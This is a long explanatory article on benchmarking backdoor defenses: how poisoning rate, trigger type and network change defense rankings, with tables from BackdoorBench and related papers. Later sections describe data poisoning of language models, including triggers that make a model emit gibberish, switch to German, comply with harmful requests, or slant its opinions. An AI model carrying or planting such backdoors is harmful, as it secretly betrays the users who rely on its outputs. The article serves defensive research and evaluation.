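# How poisoning rate and attack type change the ranking of backdoor defenses

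## Backdoor attacks, defenses and the scores used to rank them

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with the training of a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs that carry a secret pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with what became its standard example, a classifier for US street signs that recognizes a stop sign unless it has a particular sticker on it, in which case the classifier reports a speed limit. Accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than 1%, so the usual test on held-out data does not reveal the attack.

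Researchers soon developed defenses against backdoor attacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) collected 183 papers proposing such defenses, all from leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and asked which defense a practitioner should deploy. Benchmarks rank the defenses, but the order depends on how much of the training data the attacker altered and what the trigger looks like, and a defender usually knows neither. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that the same defense did well in one setup and poorly in another. Most existing measurements are on small image classifiers. Over 73% of the defenses in their collection had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

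### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky distributes, contains 60,000 32×32-pixel color images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. The training set has 50,000 images (5,000 per class) and the test set has 10,000 (1,000 per class).

In one patch attack, the attacker takes a training picture of a truck, turns a 3×3 block of pixels in the bottom-right corner white, and changes the label from "truck" to "airplane". Airplane is the target class, the label the attacker wants the model to give any picture with the white square. Wu, Chen and colleagues list these settings for their benchmark's patch attack in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. The square covers 9 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. The attacker alters a few hundred other pictures the same way and adds them all to the training set, and the victim trains on the whole set as usual. The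 trained model still labels a new photograph of a truck "truck", but it labels the same photograph "airplane" when the white square is added to the corner. It also labels a frog or a ship with the square "airplane".

The model learns to rely on the white square because nothing else in a truck picture supports the label "airplane". The poisoned pictures therefore produce large errors early in training, and these strongly influence the weights. The square is the one feature all the poisoned pictures share, so relying on it is the easiest way to reduce the errors. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that about 75 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to work on CIFAR-10. They also tried stamping the trigger only on pictures that already belonged to the target class, without changing the labels. That attack mostly failed, because the model could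 classify those pictures by their ordinary features, such as an airplane's wings, and had little need for the trigger. Even with a quarter of the target class stamped, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

Attacks that change labels, like the truck example, are dirty-label attacks. Clean-label attacks leave every label correct, which helps them get past a human inspector, but they need an extra technique to make the model learn the trigger.

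### The poisoning rate, in pictures

The poisoning rate is the share of all training samples that have been altered. On CIFAR-10, the five rates that recur in the benchmarks correspond to between 50 and 5,000 poisoned pictures. The table also gives the share of pictures labeled "airplane" that are poisoned. For a dirty-label attack, the calculation assumes that the attacker takes pictures from the other nine classes and adds them to the 5,000 real airplanes.

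| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Poisoned share of the target class, dirty-label | Poisoned share of the target class, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 500 | 9% | 10% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 100% |

A 10% poisoning rate is larger than it sounds. If the attack changes labels, half of the images labeled "airplane" are not airplanes, and if it is a clean-label attack, every airplane image in the training set has been altered. Turner and colleagues found that a model trained in the clean-label case misclassified the entire target class whenever the trigger was absent, because the trigger alone had been enough to identify the class during training.

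Papers also differ in whether they calculate the poisoning rate from one class or the whole training set. Turner and colleagues report it as a share of a single class, so their 6% is 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Comparing their 6% directly with a benchmark's 5% of the whole training set overstates their rate by a factor of ten.

### Eight triggers that recur

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *BackdoorBench*, built their benchmark around eight attacks, and most later comparisons reuse the same ones:

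- BadNets pastes a small fixed patch onto the picture, as in the truck example.
- Blended lays a whole second image over the picture at low opacity (in BackdoorBench, Hello Kitty at 20%); *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), the original paper, reports a success rate above 97% from 115 poisoned samples.
- LC, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, distorts target-class pictures slightly until a classifier struggles to recognize them, then adds a corner pattern for the model to fall back on.
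- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), superimposes a sine-wave ripple on target-class pictures and keeps their labels.
- LF, for low-frequency, comes from Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, who noticed that many triggers leave abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes and designed a smooth one that does not.
- SSBA, described in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each picture as invisible noise, and the noise differs from picture to picture.
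- Input-aware, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), trains a generator that draws a separate trigger for every picture, and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger borrowed from another picture.
- WaNet, from *WaNet* (2021), pastes nothing on the picture and bends it slightly with a smooth warping field.

LC and SIG are the clean-label attacks in this list. Input-aware and WaNet require the attacker to control the training process, while the others require control of only the data. A later and larger comparison, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), keeps seven of the eight attacks, replaces LC with BPP, and tests them at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

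### Two kinds of defense and what each one needs

Separation defenses try to distinguish poisoned training samples from clean ones, then remove the poisoned samples, relabel them, or train the model to unlearn them. The defender therefore needs the poisoned dataset and the means to train a model on it. This group includes activation clustering (AC), spectral signatures, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD).

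Purification defenses repair a model after it has been trained. Most need a small set of samples known to be clean. BackdoorBench gives these defenses 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The simplest defense, fine-tuning (FT), continues ordinary training on the clean images. Fine-pruning (FP) first deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the model. Neural attention distillation (NAD), neural cleanse (NC), adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and I-BAU are more elaborate purification defenses.

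A single ranking table often lists both kinds of defense, although they suit different people. Someone who downloads a trained model from a public repository has no poisoned dataset to sort through, so they can't use even the best separation defense in the table. Someone who scraped a dataset from the web may have no subset they know is clean. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defenses act after training and about a third during it.

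### Three measurements

After attack and defense have both run, BackdoorBench measures the model in three ways. Clean accuracy (C-Acc) is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test pictures that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write this as a conditional probability,

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target class | true class ≠ target class ],

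where T adds the trigger to picture x and f is the model. The condition excludes pictures of real airplanes, since calling those "airplane" is no success for the attacker. On CIFAR-10 it leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 test pictures. Robust accuracy (R-Acc) is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to their true class in spite of the trigger.

For the white-square attack at a 10% poisoning rate, with no defense, Wu and colleagues report a C-Acc of 91.32%, an ASR of 95.03% and an R-Acc of 4.67%. Of the 9,000 triggered images, the model classifies about 8,553 as airplanes, the target class, and 420 correctly. It assigns the remaining 27 to other classes, which is why ASR and R-Acc can add up to less than 100%. A defense may stop the trigger from producing the target label without restoring the correct one, and only R-Acc measures whether the correct label is restored.

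A defender wants a low ASR, but a defense can achieve one by ruining the classifier along with the backdoor. Wu and colleagues applied ABL to a vision transformer, a different family of image model, that BadNets had poisoned at 10%. ASR fell from 94.11% to 0.00%, but C-Acc also fell, from 94.58% to 10.00%, and R-Acc was 11.11%. A model that gave every picture the same non-airplane label would produce exactly these scores, because it would be right on 1,000 of 10,000 clean pictures and 1,000 of 9,000 triggered ones.

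### The defense effectiveness rating

To rank defenses by one number, that number has to charge for lost accuracy. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced the defense effectiveness rating (DER) for this purpose, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in the extended *BackdoorBench*, adopted it:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in C-Acc) + 1) / 2

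The drops in ASR and clean accuracy are measured from the undefended model to the defended one, as fractions between 0 and 1. Adding 1 and halving keeps the score between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Because of the two max terms, a defense gets no credit for raising clean accuracy and no penalty for raising the ASR.

Zhu and colleagues' results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 give a case to work through. The undefended model had a C-Acc of 91.82% and an ASR of 93.79%. ANP left it at 91.65% and 3.83%:

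- fall in ASR: 0.9379 − 0.0383 = 0.8996
- fall in C-Acc: 0.9182 − 0.9165 = 0.0017
- DER: (0.8996 − 0.0017 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.949

ABL had a lower ASR than ANP, at 0.00%, but its C-Acc fell to 80.10%. The same formula gives a DER of (0.9379 − 0.1172 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.910. ABL therefore ranks above ANP by ASR but below it by DER, even though the attack is the same. DER gives a percentage point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, and the operator of a medical classifier might well weight them differently.

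A defense that does nothing scores 0.5 on this scale, not 0. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, NC left the LF backdoor entirely in place, with an ASR of 99.06% before and after, and received 0.5. The ruined transformer scores about 0.55 by the same formula. A score near 0.5 therefore means that the defense failed, either by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining the model. Most useful comparisons are between scores of roughly 0.8 and 1, though a weak attack also lowers the highest score that any defense can reach.

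### Rankings and rank reversals

A condition is one combination of attack, poisoning rate, dataset and model architecture. Ranking defenses under a condition means running each one under that condition and sorting them by a chosen score. A rank reversal occurs when defense A beats defense B under one condition and loses to it under another.

Zhu and colleagues' main table contains a stark one. On CIFAR-10, with the same 18-layer network (PreAct-ResNet18) and the same 5% of clean data, they ran fine-tuning and fine-pruning against Blended and against a clean-label attack:

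| Attack | Undefended ASR | ASR after FT | ASR after FP | DER of FT | DER of FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 97.71% | 82.22% | 8.32% | 0.573 | 0.943 |
| Clean-label | 99.93% | 10.76% | 78.72% | 0.946 | 0.606 |

Fine-tuning barely helps against Blended, while fine-pruning nearly removes the backdoor. Against the clean-label attack, their ranking reverses under both ASR and DER. The ASR gaps between the two defenses, 74 and 68 points, are too wide for the choice of score to change the ranking. A defender who looked only at the Blended results would therefore choose the less effective of the two against the clean-label attack.

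Other differences in the same table are much smaller. Against BadNets, the ASR was 1.70% after plain fine-tuning and 1.63% after FT-SAM, the variant Zhu and colleagues proposed. That is a difference of about six images out of 9,000. If the two defenses swapped ranks at another poisoning rate, that would meet the definition of a rank reversal, but retraining the same model from a different random starting point could plausibly swap them too.

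## How the poisoning rate changes the attack before any defense acts

Every purification defense starts from a model that an attack has already altered, and the poisoning rate largely decides how strong the backdoor in that model is. Wu and colleagues ran their eight attacks on CIFAR-10 at five rates, training the same network (PreAct-ResNet18) each time. With no defense, they measured these ASRs, in percent:

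| Attack | 0.1% (50 pictures) | 0.5% (250) | 1% (500) | 5% (2,500) | 10% (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.23 | 50.06 | 74.73 | 88.74 | 95.03 |
| Blended | 56.11 | 93.30 | 94.88 | 99.61 | 99.92 |
| LC | 4.67 | 18.61 | 90.63 | 99.50 | 99.92 |
| SIG | 41.27 | 82.43 | 83.40 | 97.09 | 98.27 |
| LF | 12.72 | 75.09 | 86.46 | 98.03 | 99.28 |
| SSBA | 1.62 | 35.67 | 73.44 | 94.91 | 97.86 |
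| Input-aware | 47.32 | 56.06 | 79.18 | 90.20 | 98.26 |
| WaNet | 0.78 | 1.12 | 12.63 | 85.50 | 89.73 |

Every attack gets stronger each time the poisoning rate rises, but the big jumps come at different rates. LC's success rate rises from 18.61% to 90.63% between 250 and 500 poisoned pictures, while WaNet hardly works at 500 and works well at 2,500. At a 10% poisoning rate, seven of the eight attacks succeed more than 95% of the time, so they differ little. At 0.1%, only Blended succeeds more than half the time, presumably because a visible image laid over the whole picture is easier to learn from 50 examples than nine white pixels or a faint warp.

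### When there is no backdoor to remove

At a 0.1% poisoning rate, BadNets gets 1.23% of the triggered test pictures classified as "airplane", or about 111 of 9,000. Some would have been classified that way without the trigger. The model gets 6.39% of ordinary pictures wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.7% of pictures would be wrongly given each label. The model gives the correct label to 93.24% of triggered pictures, against 93.61% of ordinary ones, so the white square has almost no effect and the attack has failed.

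This model will still have a very low ASR after a defense. Fine-tuning, for example, leaves an ASR of 1.20%, which would be an excellent result at a 10% poisoning rate but here is the same as using no defense.

DER avoids this flaw by counting the fall in ASR, but it has a related one, because its maximum depends on the undefended ASR. A perfect defense, which brings ASR to zero and loses no clean accuracy, scores (1 + undefended ASR) / 2. Against BadNets, this maximum is 0.975 at a 10% poisoning rate, 0.874 at 1%, 0.750 at 0.5% and 0.506 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a perfect defense scores only 0.006 more than doing nothing, while losing one percentage point of clean accuracy lowers the score by 0.005. A DER ranking under that condition therefore mostly reflects how well each defense preserves clean accuracy.

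The rate at which an attack starts to work also depends on the network. These are the undefended ASRs for BadNets on CIFAR-10 across the five architectures in the benchmark's supplement:

| Architecture | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 1.23 | 50.06 | 74.73 | 88.74 | 95.03 |
| VGG-19 | 1.22 | 3.71 | 83.98 | 94.36 | 95.93 |
| DenseNet-161 | 1.57 | 1.80 | 16.32 | 79.87 | 89.68 |
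| MobileNetV3-Large | 1.61 | 1.93 | 3.29 | 90.00 | 93.39 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.80 | 5.89 | 9.51 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the same 500 poisoned images produce a strong backdoor in VGG-19 and almost none in MobileNetV3. EfficientNet-B3 never learns the trigger, but it also learns the ordinary task poorly, with a clean accuracy of 57.48% at the 10% rate. Averaging defense results across architectures at 1% would therefore include models that had no real backdoor to remove.

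When the attacker poisons few pictures, it matters which ones. In the extended benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three strategies that use a clean model's predictions to pick pictures that are hard for it to classify. At a 1% rate, random selection and the strategy of picking pictures where the clean model's top two classes were nearly tied generally gave a higher ASR than the other two strategies. At 10%, most strategies performed about the same. They also note that repeating an attack with a new random selection often changes its strength substantially.

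### Share or number

CIFAR-10 results alone can't show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned images or on their number, because the training set is always the same size and the two rise together.

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures, gives a rough test of whether the poisoning rate alone predicts ASR. A 0.1% rate there means about 1,280 poisoned pictures. At that rate, Wu and colleagues measured an ASR of 75.86% for BadNets and 98.59% for Blended. The same rate on CIFAR-10 had given 1.23% and 56.11%, so the rate alone is a poor predictor across these two datasets.

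The number of poisoned pictures predicts the ImageNet results much better than the rate does. On CIFAR-10, 1,280 poisoned pictures would be a rate of about 2.6%, which falls between two measured rates. BadNets succeeded 74.73% of the time at the lower rate and 88.74% at the higher one, and Blended succeeded 94.88% and 99.61% of the time. Both ImageNet results fall within the corresponding range. The poisoned share of the target class, a third possible predictor, fits the BadNets results less well. The 1,280 poisoned pictures on ImageNet roughly equal the number of real ones in the class. The same is true on CIFAR-10 at a 10% rate, but BadNets reached 95.03% at that rate, well above its ImageNet result.

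These are only two data points, and the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes. For images, the number of poisoned samples can't be the only factor. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equally large training sets, so a 5% rate poisons the same number of images in both, yet BadNets was weaker on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100 being the harder dataset. The attack was stronger again on Tiny ImageNet, which they attribute to a larger trigger.

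### Near-constant numbers in language models

A cleaner test holds the number of poisoned samples fixed and changes the amount of clean data around them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this by training language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three seeds, for 72 models in all.

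The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

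The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, although the poisoned share of its training text was about 22 times smaller.

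Gibberish is an easy behavior to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. To save compute, they resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs at different rates reached similar ASRs after training on the same number of poisoned samples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. ASR changed a lot with the number of poisoned samples but little with the amount of clean data.

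As an exception, the attack in the Pythia runs needed more poisoned samples when the attacker packed many of them into the same training batch. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned data. A model updates its weights once per batch, so 100 poisoned samples influence 50 updates when spread over 50 batches but only four when packed into four.

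A 0.1% poisoning rate is a weak attack on CIFAR-10 because it amounts to only 50 images. On a web-scale dataset, even a far smaller share can create a working backdoor, and a defense that sorts training data then has to find much rarer poisoned examples.

### High rates, and a defense that depends on them

In most of this work, the attacker hides poison in someone else's data and has reason to keep the rate low. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider an attacker who builds the model and publishes it for others to download. Nobody else inspects the training data, so this attacker can poison as much of it as they like. Das and colleagues therefore tested rates of 33%, 50% and 100%, as well as 5%, the usual upper end of earlier work, to stress-test defenses.

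The backdoors make Llama-2-7b-chat speak positively or negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another language model rates the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the original model's score is 0.13. The two defenses tested are CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged, runs a clean reference model beside it, and replaces any word to which the suspect model assigns a suspiciously high probability.

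One of the attacks, virtual prompt injection (VPI), uses the topic itself as the trigger and trains on slanted answers written by GPT-4. For negative answers about OpenAI, in the basic version of the attack, the scores were:

| Poisoning rate | No defense | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 33% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

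Without a defense, the attack is about equally strong at every poisoning rate. CROW lowers the score by about a fifth at 5%, but at 33% and above it makes the model more negative than it was with no defense. CleanGen brings the score close to the original at every rate. The gap between the defenses therefore widens with the rate, and the attack's undefended strength can't explain that here because it barely changes. CROW also lowers accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 0.46 to between 0.35 and 0.40. CleanGen keeps it at 0.46 but needs two models in memory.

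Other attacks in the same study behaved differently. The composite backdoor attack, which fires only when several trigger words appear together, scored 0.12 at 5% poisoning and 0.37 at 100% with no defense. After CROW it scored 0.12 or 0.13 at every rate, so CROW succeeded at 100%. At 5%, the attack had not changed the model's behavior, as with BadNets with 50 pictures, so CROW had nothing to fix.

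Das and colleagues conclude that every attack except EmbedX generally gets stronger as the poisoning rate rises. They contrast this with earlier work that found a plateau, though their own VPI scores also seem to plateau. They attribute the stronger attacks at high rates to the larger amount of poisoned data, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number.

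### How a model learns and forgets poisoned samples

Many defenses assume that a model learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones. Wu and colleagues tested this for the BadNets, Blended, SSBA, LC and LF attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. The loss on triggered test images dropped within the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and settled at a low value. The loss on clean test images fell more slowly and ended much higher.

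They traced the difference to the gradient, the direction and size of the change that a set of samples asks of the weights. Early in training the poisoned pictures had a much larger average gradient than the clean ones. Their gradients also agreed with one another more. For a poisoning rate p, the average gradient over the whole training set is

g = (1 − p) · g_clean + p · g_poisoned.

For poisoned images to contribute as much to the model's updates as clean ones, their average gradient must be nine times as large at a 10% poisoning rate and 999 times as large at 0.1%. With the benchmark's batch size of 128, a batch contains about 13 poisoned images on average at the 10% rate. At 0.1%, about seven in eight batches contain none, so those updates use only clean images.

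Wu and colleagues published the loss curves only for the 10% rate, but they counted forgetting events at all five rates for BadNets, Blended and SSBA on PreAct-ResNet18. A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies a training picture correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. A poisoned picture counts as correctly classified when the model gives it the attacker's label. Clean pictures showed much the same pattern at every rate, with few events for most pictures and many for a small tail. The model often forgot poisoned pictures less than clean ones at 5% and 10%, but often forgot them more at 0.1% and 0.5%.

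Poisoned samples are easier to learn than clean ones at high poisoning rates, but often harder at low rates. This reversal can happen while the attack is still effective. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, Blended still had an ASR of 93.30%. A defense that looks for quickly learned samples could face a strong backdoor at that rate whose poisoned training images look unusually hard to learn.

Forgetting also matters after the attack. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models whose German-switching backdoor worked almost every time and trained them further on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one case the ASR dropped faster than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. They draw no rule from this because they tested only three such mixtures. Still, two models with the same undefended ASR can differ in how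 well their backdoors survive further training on clean data, which is how fine-tuning defenses work.

### What to hold fixed when comparing rates

A comparison across poisoning rates should keep the dataset, network, trigger and training recipe the same, including the batch size. It should also keep the poisoned pictures as similar as possible. For example, an experimenter can draw 5,000 pictures for the 10% rate, use 500 of them for 1%, and 50 of those for 0.1%. At each rate, every defense should get the same poisoned dataset or model.

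To separate the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the number of poisoned pictures, the experimenter has to change the amount of clean data. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned pictures are 1% of the full training set and 5% of a 10,000-picture subset. The smaller set will also produce a less accurate classifier, so the experiment needs a reference model trained on an unpoisoned set of each size.

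Clean accuracy can change with the poisoning rate even on the full dataset. For LC, it was 93.29% at a 5% rate and 84.59% at 10%, where no unaltered airplane images remain. DER does not count any accuracy that a defense restores.

Attack strength is hard to separate from the poisoning rate because it rises with the rate. This matters when testing whether having few poisoned samples in itself makes a defense less effective, but not to a defender who expects an attacker to control 1% of the data and would face the weaker attack anyway. One option is to compare defenses only at rates where the attack already works. Blended's attack success rate (ASR) stays between 93.30% and 99.92% from a 0.5% poisoning rate upward, but BadNets still gains 20 percentage points between 1% and 10%. Another option is to strengthen the trigger at low rates. In the supplement's tests, widening the BadNets patch from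 one pixel to 5×5 raised the ASR from 64.61% to 97.87%, but a bigger patch is a different trigger, and defenses may react to that too.

Every defended attack success rate (ASR) should appear next to the undefended one. Rankings of how well defenses remove backdoors should exclude the results for BadNets, SSBA and WaNet at a 0.1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18.

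## Defense rankings at different poisoning rates in two large benchmarks

BackdoorBench and the comparison by Abad and colleagues both test many defenses at several poisoning rates, so the defenses can be ranked separately at each rate. In BackdoorBench, lowering the rate from 10% to 5% moves DBD from last of seven defenses to second, and NAD from fourth to last. This is for one network on CIFAR-10, and the ranking changes much less on another network.

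### How BackdoorBench is built

For the 2022 version, Wu and colleagues tested eight attacks against nine defenses and against no defense, at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and five networks. That makes 8 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 evaluations, of which 800 are undefended baselines. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Every network was trained with a basic recipe and no data augmentation. Trained this way, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

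Some combinations can't be run. ANP needs batch-normalization layers, which the benchmark's VGG-19 lacks, and a clean-label attack can't poison more pictures than the target class contains.

Wu and colleagues kept each defense's settings fixed across all conditions. They used the values recommended in the defense's original paper or, if there were none, searched for values that roughly reproduced its published result. A defense's settings may therefore suit one poisoning rate and not the others. This is fair in one respect, because a real defender doesn't know the poisoning rate and can't tune for it.

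The extended version has 20 attacks, 32 defenses, five rates, four networks and four datasets. A full grid would have 51,200 attack-defense pairs, and Wu and colleagues report 11,492, or about 22%. An average over the extended results could therefore compare defenses that were tested against different attacks. In the 2022 results for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, every defense was tested against all eight attacks at all five rates.

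### Seven defenses at five rates

The table gives the mean ASR over the eight attacks, followed by the mean clean accuracy, both in percent. Each underlying result comes from a single run with random seed 0.

| Defense | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 97.3 / 90.2 | 94.2 / 92.9 | 74.4 / 93.0 | 51.5 / 93.0 | 20.7 / 93.3 |
| ANP | 1.4 / 84.8 | 3.0 / 87.3 | 11.0 / 88.0 | 11.5 / 89.1 | 6.8 / 88.3 |
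| ABL | 11.4 / 74.9 | 48.2 / 68.5 | 37.4 / 69.1 | 57.0 / 66.0 | 10.9 / 71.9 |
| NC | 27.1 / 90.6 | 59.5 / 92.0 | 41.7 / 91.8 | 39.5 / 92.0 | 12.9 / 91.3 |
| NAD | 34.0 / 91.7 | 78.6 / 92.7 | 63.5 / 93.2 | 47.1 / 93.5 | 21.3 / 93.6 |
| FT | 35.4 / 91.9 | 74.7 / 92.8 | 62.5 / 93.4 | 45.3 / 93.5 | 20.7 / 93.5 |
| FP | 45.8 / 91.5 | 72.1 / 92.9 | 59.6 / 93.1 | 44.8 / 93.2 | 17.4 / 93.2 |
| DBD | 52.0 / 69.5 | 30.8 / 78.0 | 14.1 / 75.8 | 11.3 / 76.5 | 4.7 / 77.2 |

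Sorting each column by ASR gives these ranks, with 1 the best:

| Defense | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ABL | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| NC | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| NAD | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| FT | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| FP | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| DBD | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

ANP ranks first or second at every poisoning rate. Its second place at 0.5% is effectively a tie with DBD, whose mean is only 0.2 points lower. The large changes in rank are DBD's rise and ABL's fall to last place at 0.5%.

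All five purification defenses (ANP, NC, NAD, FT and FP) leave a higher ASR at a 5% poisoning rate than at 10%, even though the undefended attacks are slightly weaker at 5%. Fine-tuning, for example, leaves an ASR of 35.4% at the 10% rate and 74.7% at the 5% rate. Wu and colleagues noticed the same pattern on several networks, where some ASR curves climb as the rate increases and then drop sharply. A defender who tests only at 10%, expecting the heaviest poisoning to be the hardest case, would overestimate these defenses.

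The ranking at a 0.1% poisoning rate deserves little weight because the mean for fine-tuning equals the mean with no defense. Excluding BadNets, SSBA and WaNet, which plant no real backdoor at that rate, does not change the ranking.

### What the averages hide

At the 10% poisoning rate, DBD's mean ASR was 52%, but its ASR was above 99% against Blended, SIG, LF and SSBA and below 9% against the other four attacks. At 5%, it still failed against Blended and SIG, but its ASR fell to 15.67% against LF and 11.34% against SSBA. Those two drops account for essentially all of the 21-point improvement in DBD's mean ASR, and so for its move from last place to second.

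ABL went the other way. At 10% its only failure was against Input-aware, at 90.16%. At 5% it also failed against LC, LF and WaNet, each with an ASR above 95%. With eight attacks, one complete failure adds about 12 points to the mean, so the ranking is close to a count of failures. Here is the number of attacks that kept an ASR above 50% after each defense:

| Poisoning rate | ANP | ABL | NC | NAD | FT | FP | DBD |
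|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

ABL and DBD, the two defenses whose rankings change most, also reduce clean accuracy most. At every poisoning rate, they lower mean clean accuracy by at least 14 points, while ANP lowers it by four to six and the others by less than two. Many defenders would reject ABL and DBD for that reason alone.

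Without them, the ranking is much steadier. ANP comes first and NC second at all five rates. FP, FT and NAD follow in that order at the four lower rates and in reverse order at 10%. Of these five defenses, only FP, FT and NAD ever score within three points of each other. At 10%, for instance, NAD beats FT by only 1.5 points, and a new random seed could reverse their order.

### Measuring the change with Kendall's tau

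Kendall's tau expresses how well two rankings agree. For every pair of defenses, check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are n defenses with no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and equal numbers of agreements and disagreements give 0. Each disagreement is a rank reversal.

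Seven defenses make 21 pairs. The orders at the two highest rates are:

- 10%: ANP, ABL, NC, NAD, FT, FP, DBD
- 5%: ANP, DBD, ABL, NC, FP, FT, NAD

DBD overtakes ABL, NC, NAD, FT and FP, which reverses five pairs. NAD, FT and FP also appear in the opposite order, which reverses three more. The other 13 pairs agree, so τ = (13 − 8)/21 ≈ 0.24. This agreement is weak, since a random ordering of the seven defenses would match the 10% order at least this well about 28% of the time.

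| τ between rates | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| 5% | | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 1% | | | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 0.5% | | | | 0.62 |

The ranking at 10% is unlike the others. The rankings at 5% and 1% are identical, although there are five times as many poisoned pictures at 5%. So the ranking doesn't change steadily as the rate falls, and a benchmark run only at 10% would poorly predict the rankings at the other four rates.

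LC and SIG alter every picture in the target class at 10% poisoning, which may explain part of the change in rankings. Dropping both attacks raises τ between the 10% and 5% rankings only to 0.33. Treating gaps of less than three points as ties also gives 0.33.

The choice of defenses affects τ more. BackdoorBench's other two defenses, activation clustering and spectral signatures, leave a mean ASR above 90% at both rates and take the bottom two places. Including them raises τ to 0.56 even though the order of the other seven changes just as much between the two rates, so a few consistently bad defenses can make a benchmark's rankings look stable.

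### The same comparison on other networks

Repeating the calculation for two other networks gives quite different answers:

| Network | Order at 10% | Order at 5% | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | ANP, ABL, NC, NAD, FT, FP, DBD | ANP, DBD, ABL, NC, FP, FT, NAD | 0.24 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | NAD, FT, FP, NC, ANP, ABL, DBD | FT, NAD, NC, ANP, ABL, DBD, FP | 0.52 |
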